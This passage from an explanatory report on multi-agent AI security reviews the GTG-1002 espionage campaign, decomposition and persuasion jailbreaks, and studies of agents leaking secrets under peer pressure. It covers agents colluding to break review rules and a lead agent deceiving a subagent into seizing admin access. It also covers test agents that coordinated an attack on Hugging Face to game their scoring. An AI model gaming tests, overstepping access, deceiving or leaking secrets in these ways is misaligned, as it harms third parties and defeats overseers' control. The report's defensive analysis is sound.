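A provider can achieve this by withholding answers at random. If the worst single answer could leak *L*, the provider returns a real answer with probability ε/*L* (or always, if *L* is no larger than ε) and otherwise returns nothing. With *L* = 1 in the example above, users would get a real answer 1% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues offer the method to illustrate the trade-off. It would not be commercially viable.

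The guarantee also depends on information that a provider may not have. The provider has to specify which answers are harmful and what attackers might already believe, and withholding an answer must itself reveal nothing. The provider also has to know *k*. An attacker with 20 accounts that the provider can't link may ask 20 times as many questions as the provider has allowed for, so a per-account limit would not limit the total.

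### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known real case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. According to the report, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" and attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

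In the full report, the operators posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. In Anthropic's shorter announcement, they instead told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. Both accounts describe a claim of authority that Claude could not check, much like the invented administrators' claims in *TAMAS*.

The operators' software also divided the work, using Claude as an orchestrator to break each attack into technical tasks for other instances of Claude. Anthropic says each task looked legitimate in isolation and the instances lacked the wider malicious context. The software tracked progress and combined results from many sessions. People chose the targets and approved the most serious steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to intrusion. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions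 per campaign, and that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

The false role seems to have mattered at least as much as dividing the task. Scanning a network or testing passwords is legitimate if the network's owner has agreed to a security test, and a crime otherwise. Many of the tasks would have looked suspicious without the cover story, however small they were. Some instances also sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which is hard to present as harmless even as a separate task. GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence that attackers combine division with deception, but weaker evidence that division alone would have worked.

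It is also unclear whether the campaign divided the task between accounts, users or models. Anthropic banned several accounts but does not say that the operators used them to hide the connection between requests. More than one person took part, but Anthropic does not say that each obtained a harmless piece of the task. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, so it cannot say whether the operators also used other companies' models.

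Outsiders cannot check much of the account. The report names no victims and does not set out the evidence for the attribution. It bases the 80–90% estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, without giving the calculation. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The share of work Claude did is also a poor measure of what it achieved. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

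### The dispute over harmless pieces

One objection to refusing the pieces is that they are harmless and often freely available, so refusals would punish ordinary users and barely inconvenience an attacker. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that much of the information models withhold because it might help with crimes is available in public libraries, on Wikipedia and elsewhere online, and that whether it does harm depends on the context. The objection is stronger for the pieces of a decomposition attack, which by definition are requests that a service should grant when it sees them alone.

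The simulation by Sun and colleagues gives some idea of how stopping these attacks would affect ordinary users. It used 91 programming tasks, which required 365 different pieces of functionality, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. The researchers gave one monitor perfect information about which piece each request would supply. On the test tasks, it could stop every attack only by also blocking 22% of the harmless requests for those pieces, because it could not identify which answers someone would later combine.

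Most users might never notice, since few of them ask for functions an attacker needs. If 1% of harmless requests were for these functions and the monitor blocked nothing else, it would block about 0.2% of all harmless requests. But for the people who asked for these functions, it would block more than one in five of those requests. These figures are only illustrative, because language models wrote the harmless requests and nobody knows how common such requests are in real traffic.

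Defenders of stricter controls reply that what matters is how much the whole set of answers helps an attacker. In the DecompBench experiment, a weak model without safeguards refused none of the 253 whole tasks but completed none of them. Gemma 4 31B likewise failed its security challenges until it could consult a stronger model. If freely available pieces were enough, these models should have done better, since refusals were not holding them back.

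That reply is right about what to measure, but the experiments don't quite measure it. They mostly compare a weak model helped by a strong one with the weak model alone. A real attacker also has a search engine, textbooks and perhaps some expertise, and might reach the same result with more time. In Glukhov and colleagues' terms, the confidence *p*(*a\**|*q*) should include whatever the attacker could learn elsewhere. If textbooks alone would raise it to 90%, the strong model adds very little.

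The objection that this help is freely available elsewhere is probably strong when the model supplies facts, as in the multiple-choice biology questions, and much weaker when the model does work for the attacker. An attacker can learn from a library how to validate an uploaded file, but would still have to write a working program that meets their specification, find its errors and start on the next one. The strong models in the coding experiments did this kind of work.

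Refusing individual requests may be the wrong response even where the help is substantial. Jones and colleagues accept that a model which only explained server logs well could help an attacker, and that its value to people fixing security flaws might outweigh this. Wang and colleagues favour measures that apply to a whole deployed system, such as detecting and banning malicious users, over relying on the model to refuse. A ban does not affect honest users if the provider bans the right person, but the provider can ban someone for a divided task only after connecting the requests.

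## Can agents persuade other agents to break their rules?

Persuasion has to overcome an agent's refusal, whereas dividing a task avoids one because no single request breaks a rule. When persuasion works, other agents' messages lead the agent to break a rule that it may even have cited.

An attacker may direct the persuasion. The fraudster could have a language model write to the purchasing system and argue with the compliance agent until it approves the sham supplier. But similar pressure can arise without an attacker. Suppose the research agent has to get 200 helmets delivered by Friday, and the only supplier with stock has not passed its checks. The research agent may keep asking for an exception because its task requires one, and shutting out the fraudster would not stop that. An agent can also influence others without asking for anything, by breaking a rule where they can see it.

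### Persuasion directed by an attacker

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, try to jailbreak nine target models. They gave each attacker a harmful request and told it to jailbreak the target into answering. The attacker then planned and held a ten-turn conversation with each target without human help. The 70 requests covered seven subjects, including cybercrime and weapons. Three models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

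The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests received the top score in at least one conversation. Each request had 36 chances, with four attackers and nine targets. Even if each conversation had only an independent 10% chance of success, about 98% of requests would succeed at least once (1 − 0.9³⁶).

Success rates varied widely by both target and attacker. At least one of the four attackers got a top-scoring answer from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of the requests, from GPT-4o on 61% and from Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests. Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%, partly because it often revealed its plan or tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

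When the researchers put the same requests to the targets directly, each target gave top-scoring answers to at most about 4% of them. The conversations clearly helped the attackers, but this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of persuasion, because a target had only one chance to give such an answer to a direct request and up to 40 chances when it faced four attackers for ten turns each. The targets were also chatbots from 2025 or earlier, without tools or an operator's secret to protect.

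TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* (2026) describes a more recent test that is closer to real agent work. Researchers at AE Studio asked coding agents to fix a faulty pricing service while keeping a token secret. The agents could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but those agents demanded the token and told newcomers to run an unknown setup script first. In 181 trials, the coding agents gave up the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%.

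The nine models included GPT-6.1-Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material. Pressure from the testers also made agents more likely to run the script: 34% did so when told that failure would lead to their replacement, compared with 19% otherwise.

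These agents gave in to an offer of help at least as much as to an argument. TechRadar does not report whether the ordinary forum also asked for the token. If it did not, the request for the token may explain much of the difference, and a single agent making the same offer might have been as effective as 24 agents.

An attacker may also need to write only the first message. Microsoft tested a network of agents that each acted for a different person and found that an attacker could use a trusted agent's reputation to introduce a false claim. Other agents then supported the claim with convincing but fabricated evidence. In the purchasing system, the compliance agent might resist a stranger's claim about a supplier but then accept it from three familiar agents that had all relied on that stranger.

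### A colleague who keeps asking

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested how a target agent responds to pressure from a colleague with an ordinary reason to ask. The agent had to read a configuration file and write a short status report. Its operator's one rule was never to share a particular value outside the file that held it. In the main scenario, the value was a deploy token, a credential for releasing software. Five other scenarios used values such as a reserve price or an integration code.

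A second agent, the peer, needed the value but could not read the file and never saw the rule. It shared a team channel with the target and could press its request for up to 20 rounds. A language model read the channel before writing each of the peer's messages, so the peer could respond to a refusal.

Each secret was a random string, which made leaks easy to identify. If σ is the secret and *o*ₜ is the target's output at its *t*-th call to the model, the first leak occurs at

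τ = min{*t* : σ appears in *o*ₜ},

with τ = ∞ if the secret never appears. The peer succeeds if τ is finite. This definition would miss a secret that the target reworded or encoded, but it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

In Raghav's development episodes, Qwen3-32B leaked the secret in 66 of the 152 episodes in which it had already read it (43%), and gpt-oss-20b did so in 146 of 238 (61%). Qwen3-32B leaked at the same rate in a later set, in 38 of 89 such episodes. Neither model leaked the secret in the control episodes, where the peer discussed the ordinary task and never asked for it. This is good evidence that the requests caused the leaks.

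The two percentages do not show which model is easier to persuade, because Raghav tested the models with different peers and strategies. Qwen3-32B's peer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, asked openly for the value. gpt-oss-20b refused requests that named the token, so Raghav used a different peer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which waited and then asked the model to copy a whole block of settings that included the token. Raghav chose this strategy based on the model's behavior, so the 61% does not show how often it would leak the token to an arbitrary peer. Raghav also acknowledges that the model may have leaked the token through careless copying as much as by giving in.

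It is less clear that persistence caused the leaks. In one published episode, Qwen3-32B seemed to be worn down, refusing for four rounds by citing its operator's rule and then posting the token when the peer described the request as a routine handoff. But a target with a constant 2.8% chance of leaking in each round, regardless of earlier messages, would also leak in 43% of 20-round episodes (1 − 0.972²⁰), and leaks tended to come in early rounds. Because the control peer never asked for the secret, the comparison cannot separate the effect of 20 requests from the tendency to comply with a single request, which the malware tests had already shown.

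### Teammates who change course

*AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes an experiment at the security company Check Point in which teammates' arguments made an agent more obedient to its rules. The agent ran on an unnamed frontier model and worked in a simulated finance team. It had to complete a report, but its instructions told it not to open the folder containing the file it needed. To obey, it had to stop work on the report and ask for help.

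Ten teammates posted updates on a message board, which the agent checked every time before it acted. The researchers had written all the teammates' messages, so they could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. The table shows how often the agent opened the folder. Each series of runs had its own baseline because the agent's behaviour varied between series.

| What the teammates did | Violations | Baseline |
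|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that opening the folder briefly would cost less than leaving work blocked | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate reversed its position | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates reversed their position | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates reversed their position | 98% | 44% |

In a reversal, a teammate first agreed to respect the restriction, then later said it had reconsidered and opened the file. The teammate gave no reason and did not ask the agent to do the same. Laurmaa suggests that this change looks like new information to the agent, which can more easily recognise pressure when a teammate argues for a violation from the start.

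The reversals may also have worked by making an unverified message believable. The agent cited this message, which said that the restriction had been lifted, when it explained a violation. Teammates who only insisted that the restriction had been lifted reduced violations to 11%. But if eight teammates who had accepted the restriction then opened the folder, their behaviour would be some evidence that the message was true. On this reading, the agent reasoned poorly about whether the rule still applied, rather than following the crowd in breaking a rule it believed was in force.

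In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as its reason. However, it gave no reason at all in about 90% of these cases, which leaves only around 40 explanations, so this is weaker evidence of hidden influence than the total of 400 suggests. The comparison between conditions is much better evidence that the teammates mattered.

Other work suggests that a group can change what a model does without changing its reasoning. alphasignalai's *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm's Wrong One* reports that GPT-5.4 often worked out the correct solution to a programming task and then gave the wrong answer attributed to its peers. With two simulated reviewers, this happened in 74% of trials. However, the tasks did not test whether the model would break a rule.

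Check Point tested one model in one controlled scenario, as @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* (2026) notes. The researchers calibrated that scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time without any reversals. This makes influence easier to detect, but it also means the agent needed little encouragement.

An agent that normally keeps a rule could plausibly be much harder to persuade than the one in the experiment, whose violation rate rose from 44% to 98% with eight reversals. That increase multiplied the odds of a violation (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by about 62. If eight reversals had the same effect on the odds for an agent that otherwise broke a rule 1% of the time, its violation rate would rise to about 39%. For an agent that started at 0.1%, it would rise to about 6%. A single reversal multiplied the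 odds by only 1.9, which would turn 1% into about 2%. These estimates are rough, and nobody has tested whether the effect on the odds is the same for agents with different starting rates.

The scripted teammates are another limitation. Eight colleagues would rarely all promise to obey and then all change their minds, and the scripted ones couldn't respond to the agent. In a follow-up, the researchers used messages from agents that had really broken the rule and found them equally influential, so the effect probably didn't depend on the artificial wording. The size of the group may matter more. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* reports that majority opinion had less influence on most models in larger groups. Eight teammates out of ten may therefore be more influential than 800 out of 1,000.

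### Why asking worked in one study and backfired in the other

The agent in Check Point's experiment had to break its rule to finish the report. It did so in a third of runs without any urging, so there was room for pressure to lower that rate. Raghav's target could finish its report without sharing anything, and it never leaked unless someone asked. The request gave it a reason to leak and could only raise the rate from zero.

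Check Point's teammates were also scripted, so they could not try something else when the agent replied that the rule was "categorical". Raghav's peer could read each refusal and had up to 19 more rounds to try again. The models differed too. Check Point used a frontier model, while Raghav used two small open ones, with Qwen3-32B's reasoning switched off. A stronger model may be better at recognising an argument for breaking a rule as a warning sign. Any of these differences could explain why asking worked in Raghav's study and backfired in Check Point's. Raghav did not test reversals, so that study does not conflict with Check Point's most striking result.

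The newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026) reports in *“승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* that researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere ran six models through 3,360 tasks in simulated organisations. They varied three bad influences: a peer's advice to skip a safety procedure, memories of past violations, and a superior's order to act first and get approval later. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases with none of these influences and in 60.1% with two of them. With all three, the rate fell to 50.3%.

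Arguments for breaking a rule evidently do not always backfire. But Seoul Shinmun gives no figure for the peer's advice alone, so the superior's order or the memories may account for most of the effect. The drop with all three influences fits the idea that heavy pressure looks suspicious, though it could also depend on which two influences the researchers combined.

### Rule-breaking with no attacker

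In the studies so far, researchers told a peer agent what to ask for or wrote its messages. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* (2026) describes an experiment by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang that gave agents only an incentive to break a rule. Pairs of agents each completed a series of ten tasks and checked each other's work. They earned a shared bonus for every correct verdict, but they could accept a partner's work only after reading its full log. The logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn, so obeying the rule meant rejecting work that was usually correct and losing the bonus.

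Both agents broke the rule at some point in 94% of the sequences. This figure doesn't measure how often persuasion succeeded, because the pairs came to break the rule in different ways. Gemini-3.7-Flash openly negotiated an agreement to accept in 90% of its trials. GPT-5.6-Luna more often followed a partner that had broken the rule and received the bonus (62.5%). With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually decided to ignore the rule without discussing it (68%). Two copies of a model that face the same incentive may well make the same choice without either influencing the other.

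Agents can also pressure other agents by invoking authority. Skai's *«Εκμεταλλευτείτε κάθε αδυναμία»* (2026) reports a test by the security company Irregular in which a lead agent had to obtain information through its subagents. When a subagent reported that only administrators could open the document it needed, the lead agent falsely claimed that the board was furious and demanded that the subagent exploit any weakness it could find. The subagent complied, gaining administrator access and retrieving the document.

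Nobody told the agents to hack anything, as Irregular emphasises in TechRadar's *No one asked them to*, but the testers did tell the lead agent to be a strict manager and to encourage creative ways around obstacles. The case is realistic because a company could easily write such an instruction without meaning to authorise a break-in. However, it is poor evidence that agents would develop this management style unprompted.

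*Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared how models behaved as managers of other agents. Anthropic's models did not threaten their subordinates, but models from every other developer tested did. Calling the agents manager and subordinate instead of peers led to high levels of coercion among the models that made threats. These labels also made models more likely to recognise that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in deployment.

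### Recruitment in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents came to work together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

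The agents were taking a test in which they had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some of those with impossible tasks found a place where they could leave messages for one another. They then worked together to find a way to get a passing score anyway. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scoring program worked.

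About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, although some may have done so only briefly. These agents were already spending their time on a board largely devoted to cheating, so the rate is weak evidence of how an agent without that history would respond to an invitation.

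Most of the agents seem to have joined without being recruited. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Another confirmed that it worked and posted the result, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to take part. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified only 25 as acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as referring to helping their peers.

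This looks more like Check Point's reversals than like repeated requests from a colleague. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Laurmaa treats these words as a message to other agents, but Wijk and colleagues present them as the agent's own reasoning. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the words are better evidence of peer influence, because they show what the agent considered before it acted rather than what it told the others. But the posts also gave the agents a working method, which would attract an agent with an impossible task even if it ignored its peers' views of what was acceptable.

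Agents on the board did try to persuade each other directly, but mostly to recruit volunteers for experiments. These experiments would probably make a volunteer fail its own task but might help the others. One agent agreed to take part and then tried to delay. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the results would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent decided in its reasoning to go ahead, though the investigators did not confirm that it did. A second agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget for its task, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice its run. Arguments seem to have worked here, unlike in Check Point's experiment, but they persuaded agents that were already cheating to give up their own chance of success, rather than persuading an obedient agent to start cheating.

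Wijk and colleagues report that one agent declined to join the attack after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. A second agent took part but chose not to use a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risk. Wijk and colleagues also found a few cases in which agents made small changes for ethical reasons and carried on.

Agents could also restrain each other. One agent in a group engaged in hacking wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent in the group vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent did not send the email. The agents' readiness to take direction from peers had helped the attack spread, but it could apparently also stop part of it.

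It is hard to say how much of the participation was due to recruitment. About 95% of the agents were instances of the same internal OpenAI model, so many may have reached the same decision because they had the same training and the same problem. One OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might also explain why they accepted assignments, but the investigation did not cover training. A comparison with agents that never found the board would help, but the investigators' transcripts came from agents that had used the board or shown signs of taking part in the intrusion, not from all of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

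The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They believe these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could not run the main model themselves or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

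The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, to read most of the transcripts. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The number of agents that took part is probably about right, because it is based on a large body of messages. The agents' reasons for joining are much less certain, because the investigators did not have time to check the model's classifications in detail.

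## What does verifying an agent's identity prevent?

Verifying an agent's identity shows whether a message came from the sender it names and whether anyone changed it on the way. That would block most of the ways an attacker can pose as a trusted agent, but a genuine agent that makes a harmful request will still pass every check. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, so checking their identities would not have stopped them.

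### Checking a signed message

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but cannot produce new ones. In the purchasing system, an approval from the compliance agent could work like this:

1. When the company creates the compliance agent, it generates a key pair and gives the private key to the software that runs the agent. It also issues a credential, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to the compliance agent until a certain date.
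2. The compliance agent approves a supplier. Its software combines the approval with the names of the sender and recipient, the time and a serial number, and signs the whole message.
3. The payment agent's software receives the message, perhaps through the orchestrator. It checks that the company signed the credential and has not revoked it, and that the credential is still in date.
4. It uses the public key to check the signature on the message.
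5. It confirms that the message is addressed to the payment agent, that the time is recent and that the serial number is new. If any check fails, it discards the message before the payment agent's model reads it.

For content *c*, sender *s*, recipient *r*, time *t* and serial number *n*, the compliance agent's software uses the private key *k* to compute

σ = Sign(*k*, (*c*, *s*, *r*, *t*, *n*)),

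and the receiver uses the public key *K* to check that

Verify(*K*, (*c*, *s*, *r*, *t*, *n*), σ) = 1.

If anyone changes even one digit of a bank account number, the second equation no longer holds. The other fields prevent misuse of unchanged messages. Without a time and serial number, for example, a fraudster could resend last month's genuine order to pay $4,000 and receive the money twice.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact message. It doesn't prove that the sender meant well or had the right to make the request, because the software normally signs whatever the model writes.

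Many agents lack even this protection. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards institute, warns that developers often give agents API keys or bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. These are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the token Okta's testers extracted from an agent worked this way, they could have used it from any computer. NIST recommends methods that tie a token to a private key, so a thief would need both the token and the key.

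Ordinary software should check the sender's identity, because telling the model who sent a message may not change what the model does. In Lee and Tiwari's experiments, naming the sender before each message did little to stop attacks. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* also recommends controls outside the model, because the company's testers reliably defeated safeguards that depended on a model's judgement.

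Microsoft advises companies to establish an agent's identity cryptographically in high-risk settings instead of assuming it from the agent's position in a workflow. Every message between agents should carry an identity claim that the receiver can verify. This would prevent silent agent substitution unless the program answering a repeated call to the compliance agent also had that agent's private key. If agents also signed entries in shared memory, a compromised research agent could still write that a supplier has approval until December, but it couldn't sign the note as the compliance agent.

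### Limiting delegated authority

An agent that has verified a sender still has to decide whether the sender may make the request. When one agent delegates work to another, the second should receive no permission that the first lacks. If *D* is the set of permissions that the delegator holds and *G* is the set it grants, the sub-agent's effective permissions are the overlap:

*E* = *G* ∩ *D*.

If every agent in a chain follows this rule, authority can shrink at each step but never grow.

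Suppose an employee orders 200 safety helmets at $20 each, for a total of $4,000. The company lets the employee spend up to $10,000 with approved suppliers. The employee gives the orchestrator a limit of $5,000 for this order, but the orchestrator mistakenly tells the payment agent that it may spend $20,000.

| Who acts | Permission granted | Permission after applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Up to $10,000, approved suppliers | Up to $10,000, approved suppliers |
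| Orchestrator | Up to $5,000, this helmet order | Up to $5,000, this order, approved suppliers |
| Payment agent | Up to $20,000, this helmet order | Up to $5,000, this order, approved suppliers |

The payment agent can pay the $4,000, and the orchestrator's mistake does no harm. Now suppose the compromised research agent asks for a $4,000 deposit, as in the earlier confused-deputy example. The orchestrator gave the research agent permission to search the web and nothing else, so it has no payment authority to pass on:

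{pay} ∩ {search the web} = ∅.

The payment agent refuses, even though it has access to the bank account. This works only if it acts on the authority that comes with each request, not on its own access to the bank. Likewise, the orchestrator needs only the right to order a payment, not the bank credentials.

The research agent might instead tell the orchestrator that the compliance agent has delegated its supplier checks. To block this, the payment agent should require an approval signed by the compliance agent rather than rely on the orchestrator's claim that one exists. The research agent cannot produce that signature, even if its story about a backlog convinces the orchestrator.

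Some real deployments seem to lack these limits. NVIDIA's testers found several agents that held one user's credentials but answered anyone authorised to use the internal network, so one employee could use another's access. NVIDIA recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the user who invokes it. The FedScoop opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* argues for a lower limit set by the task. For example, an agent that summarises documents in one repository doesn't need the employee's access to all the others. In the formula, *D* is the employee's permissions, and the needs of the task determine *G*.

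These limits are harder to preserve when requests pass through several systems. According to Biometric Update's *AI agents operating continuously at machine speed are breaking human-centric IAM*, KuppingerCole Analysts found that under most current systems, authority becomes ambiguous when an agent acting for a user calls a second agent. Ping Identity, which sells identity products, commissioned the analysts' report. But NIST also describes ongoing work on this problem, including Transaction Tokens, a proposed specification that carries authorisation details along a chain of calls so that permissions narrow with each delegation.

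The KuppingerCole report also describes harmful combinations of permissions, which the overlap rule does not prevent. If the research agent may read confidential prices and the mail agent may write to suppliers, together they can leak the prices without either exceeding its permissions. Someone also has to decide which permissions each agent gets. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how a company can keep permissions to a minimum when it may not be able to predict what an agent will need to do. If the permissions are too narrow, agents will keep asking people for more, and people may stop reading the requests.

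### A complete design and its costs

*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* combines signatures and limited permissions with several other protections. Each agent has an identifier that its owner controls and credentials that last only as long as its task. A ledger shared by approved organisations stores the agents' public keys and a record of revoked credentials. The agents hold their own credentials, so personal data stays off the ledger, which nobody can erase.

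When two agents connect, they use mutual TLS. Ordinary TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, usually proves only the server's identity, while mutual TLS makes both sides prove theirs before exchanging any content. The design also puts each message in a signed envelope, because a relay could still change the message between connections. The envelope uses a binary format that can always encode the same content as the same bytes. With a text format such as JSON, a relay could make a genuine signature fail verification just by rearranging the text.

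An optional layer uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that a message satisfies a rule without revealing the private data behind it. For example, an agent could prove that a payment is under $5,000 and goes to a listed supplier without disclosing the price or the supplier's name. But a fraudulent $4,000 payment to a listed supplier would satisfy the same rule. According to the paper, malicious output can carry a valid proof, so this layer limits the damage from an attack but doesn't prevent it.

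The paper, written by employees of the telecommunications company Orange, is mainly theoretical and reports no measurements of its own for delay, cost or resistance to attack. It cites a size of 2,420 to 4,627 bytes for a type of signature designed to withstand quantum computers, which is 38 to 72 times the 64 bytes of a common current type. If ten agents each added such a signature to a message, the signatures alone would take up about 24 to 46 kilobytes. That would hardly matter on an office network but might on the drones and small devices that the paper also covers. Checking a zero-knowledge proof takes milliseconds, but creating one could take unacceptably long.

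Revocation takes time. If monitoring software detects a compromised agent, it can revoke the agent's credentials through the ledger, but the agent may open new connections before the ledger's members agree on the change. A receiver that doesn't consult the ledger may also accept the agent's certificate until it expires, which could be up to an hour later if certificates last an hour.

The manufacturer would probably need much less than this, because its purchasing agents all belong to one company, which could keep its own list of keys and revoked credentials. If the agents all run inside one program, even signatures may add little protection, because an attacker who controls the program may control every key. The paper says that some of its measures may be redundant in certain systems.

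### False agents, compromised agents and many valid agents

Suppose the purchasing system now checks signatures and follows the overlap rule. A fraudster adds a second "compliance_agent", which sends the payment agent an approval for the sham supplier. The impostor has no credential for the real agent's identity, so the payment agent's software rejects the approval. The check also catches a genuine approval altered in transit. But this protection depends on how the company issues credentials, because the impostor can obtain one for the real agent's identity if any plugin a developer installs can get a credential under a name of its choice.

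The fraudster could instead hide instructions in a quote and take over the real compliance agent, whose approval would then carry a valid signature. NVIDIA's testers did something similar without posing as an agent. They claimed to be administrators or to be debugging the system, and genuine agents regularly complied. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote access, and any messages it then signed would have been valid. Checking users' identities did help, since agents that ignored unauthorised people were much harder to attack.

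A company can also choose to trust only the version of an agent it has approved, as *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* suggests. It records a cryptographic hash (a short string computed from the files) of that version and accepts a new version only after checking it. If the hash covers the model, this should detect an attacker replacing the compliance agent's model. It would not detect the malicious quote, because reading a quote changes neither the code nor the model.

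Identity checks can still reduce the harm from a compromised agent. The overlap rule would prevent the compliance agent from ordering a payment itself, and investigators could tell from the agent's signature that it had approved the supplier.

A fraudster could also register many agents legitimately. In Microsoft's earlier example of a system that decides by vote, valid credentials would make the ten agents the attacker adds look more trustworthy without making them independent. Six agents with one owner are enough to outvote five honest agents. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

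*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* sets no limit on how many agents one owner can register. It gives each agent a trust score, based on measures such as speed, cost and the success of its proofs, and cuts off an agent whose score falls too low. The owner could then register a replacement, although a low starting score might keep the new agent away from important tasks. An owner could also build up agents' scores on small, harmless tasks before using them for fraud.

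If the system allowed only two agents per owner, the fraudster would need three owners to get six votes. But a large company may have good reasons to run thousands of agents, some for only a few minutes. Giving each owner one vote would avoid limiting how many agents they can run. Either rule requires the system to know which agents have the same owner. The fraudster could still set up several companies to count as several owners, though fees or background checks for each new owner would make that harder.

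### Signed agent cards and unfinished standards

Agent cards raise the problem of whose credentials to accept. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, in version 1.0 of Agent2Agent the publisher puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't affect the signature, and then signs it. The signature identifies the key and the address from which a client can fetch it. Both software kits the foundation discusses include functions for signing and checking cards.

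Signing agent cards is still optional in A2A 1.0, though clients should verify signatures when present, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. Developers using the AG2 agent framework have to turn on signing and checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. If a client accepts unsigned cards, a forger can leave out the signature. A forger can also sign a false card with their own key, so the client needs a list of signers it trusts.

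HumanAssisted's *A2A Interoperability* describes an open-source project with three settings for verifying an agent's identity. One accepts every agent, and the default requires only that an agent's card include the project's provenance extension. The strict setting requires the card's signer to be on the client's own list. Only this setting would reliably exclude a fraudster who imitated the screening firm and signed the card with a new key.

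A trusted key could also help if an attacker broke into the real firm's website and replaced its card. An approved list of web domains would not catch this. If the manufacturer already had the firm's public key, it would reject the replacement unless the attacker had also stolen the private key. But if the manufacturer fetched the public key from the same website each time, the attacker could replace both the card and the key.

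*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, would go further. It would require an agent that presents a card to prove that it holds the private key matching the public key in the card. Without this proof, an impostor could copy a genuine signed card and present it as its own. The draft was due to expire on 1 September 2026 unless renewed, and its publication does not mean that the IETF has endorsed it.

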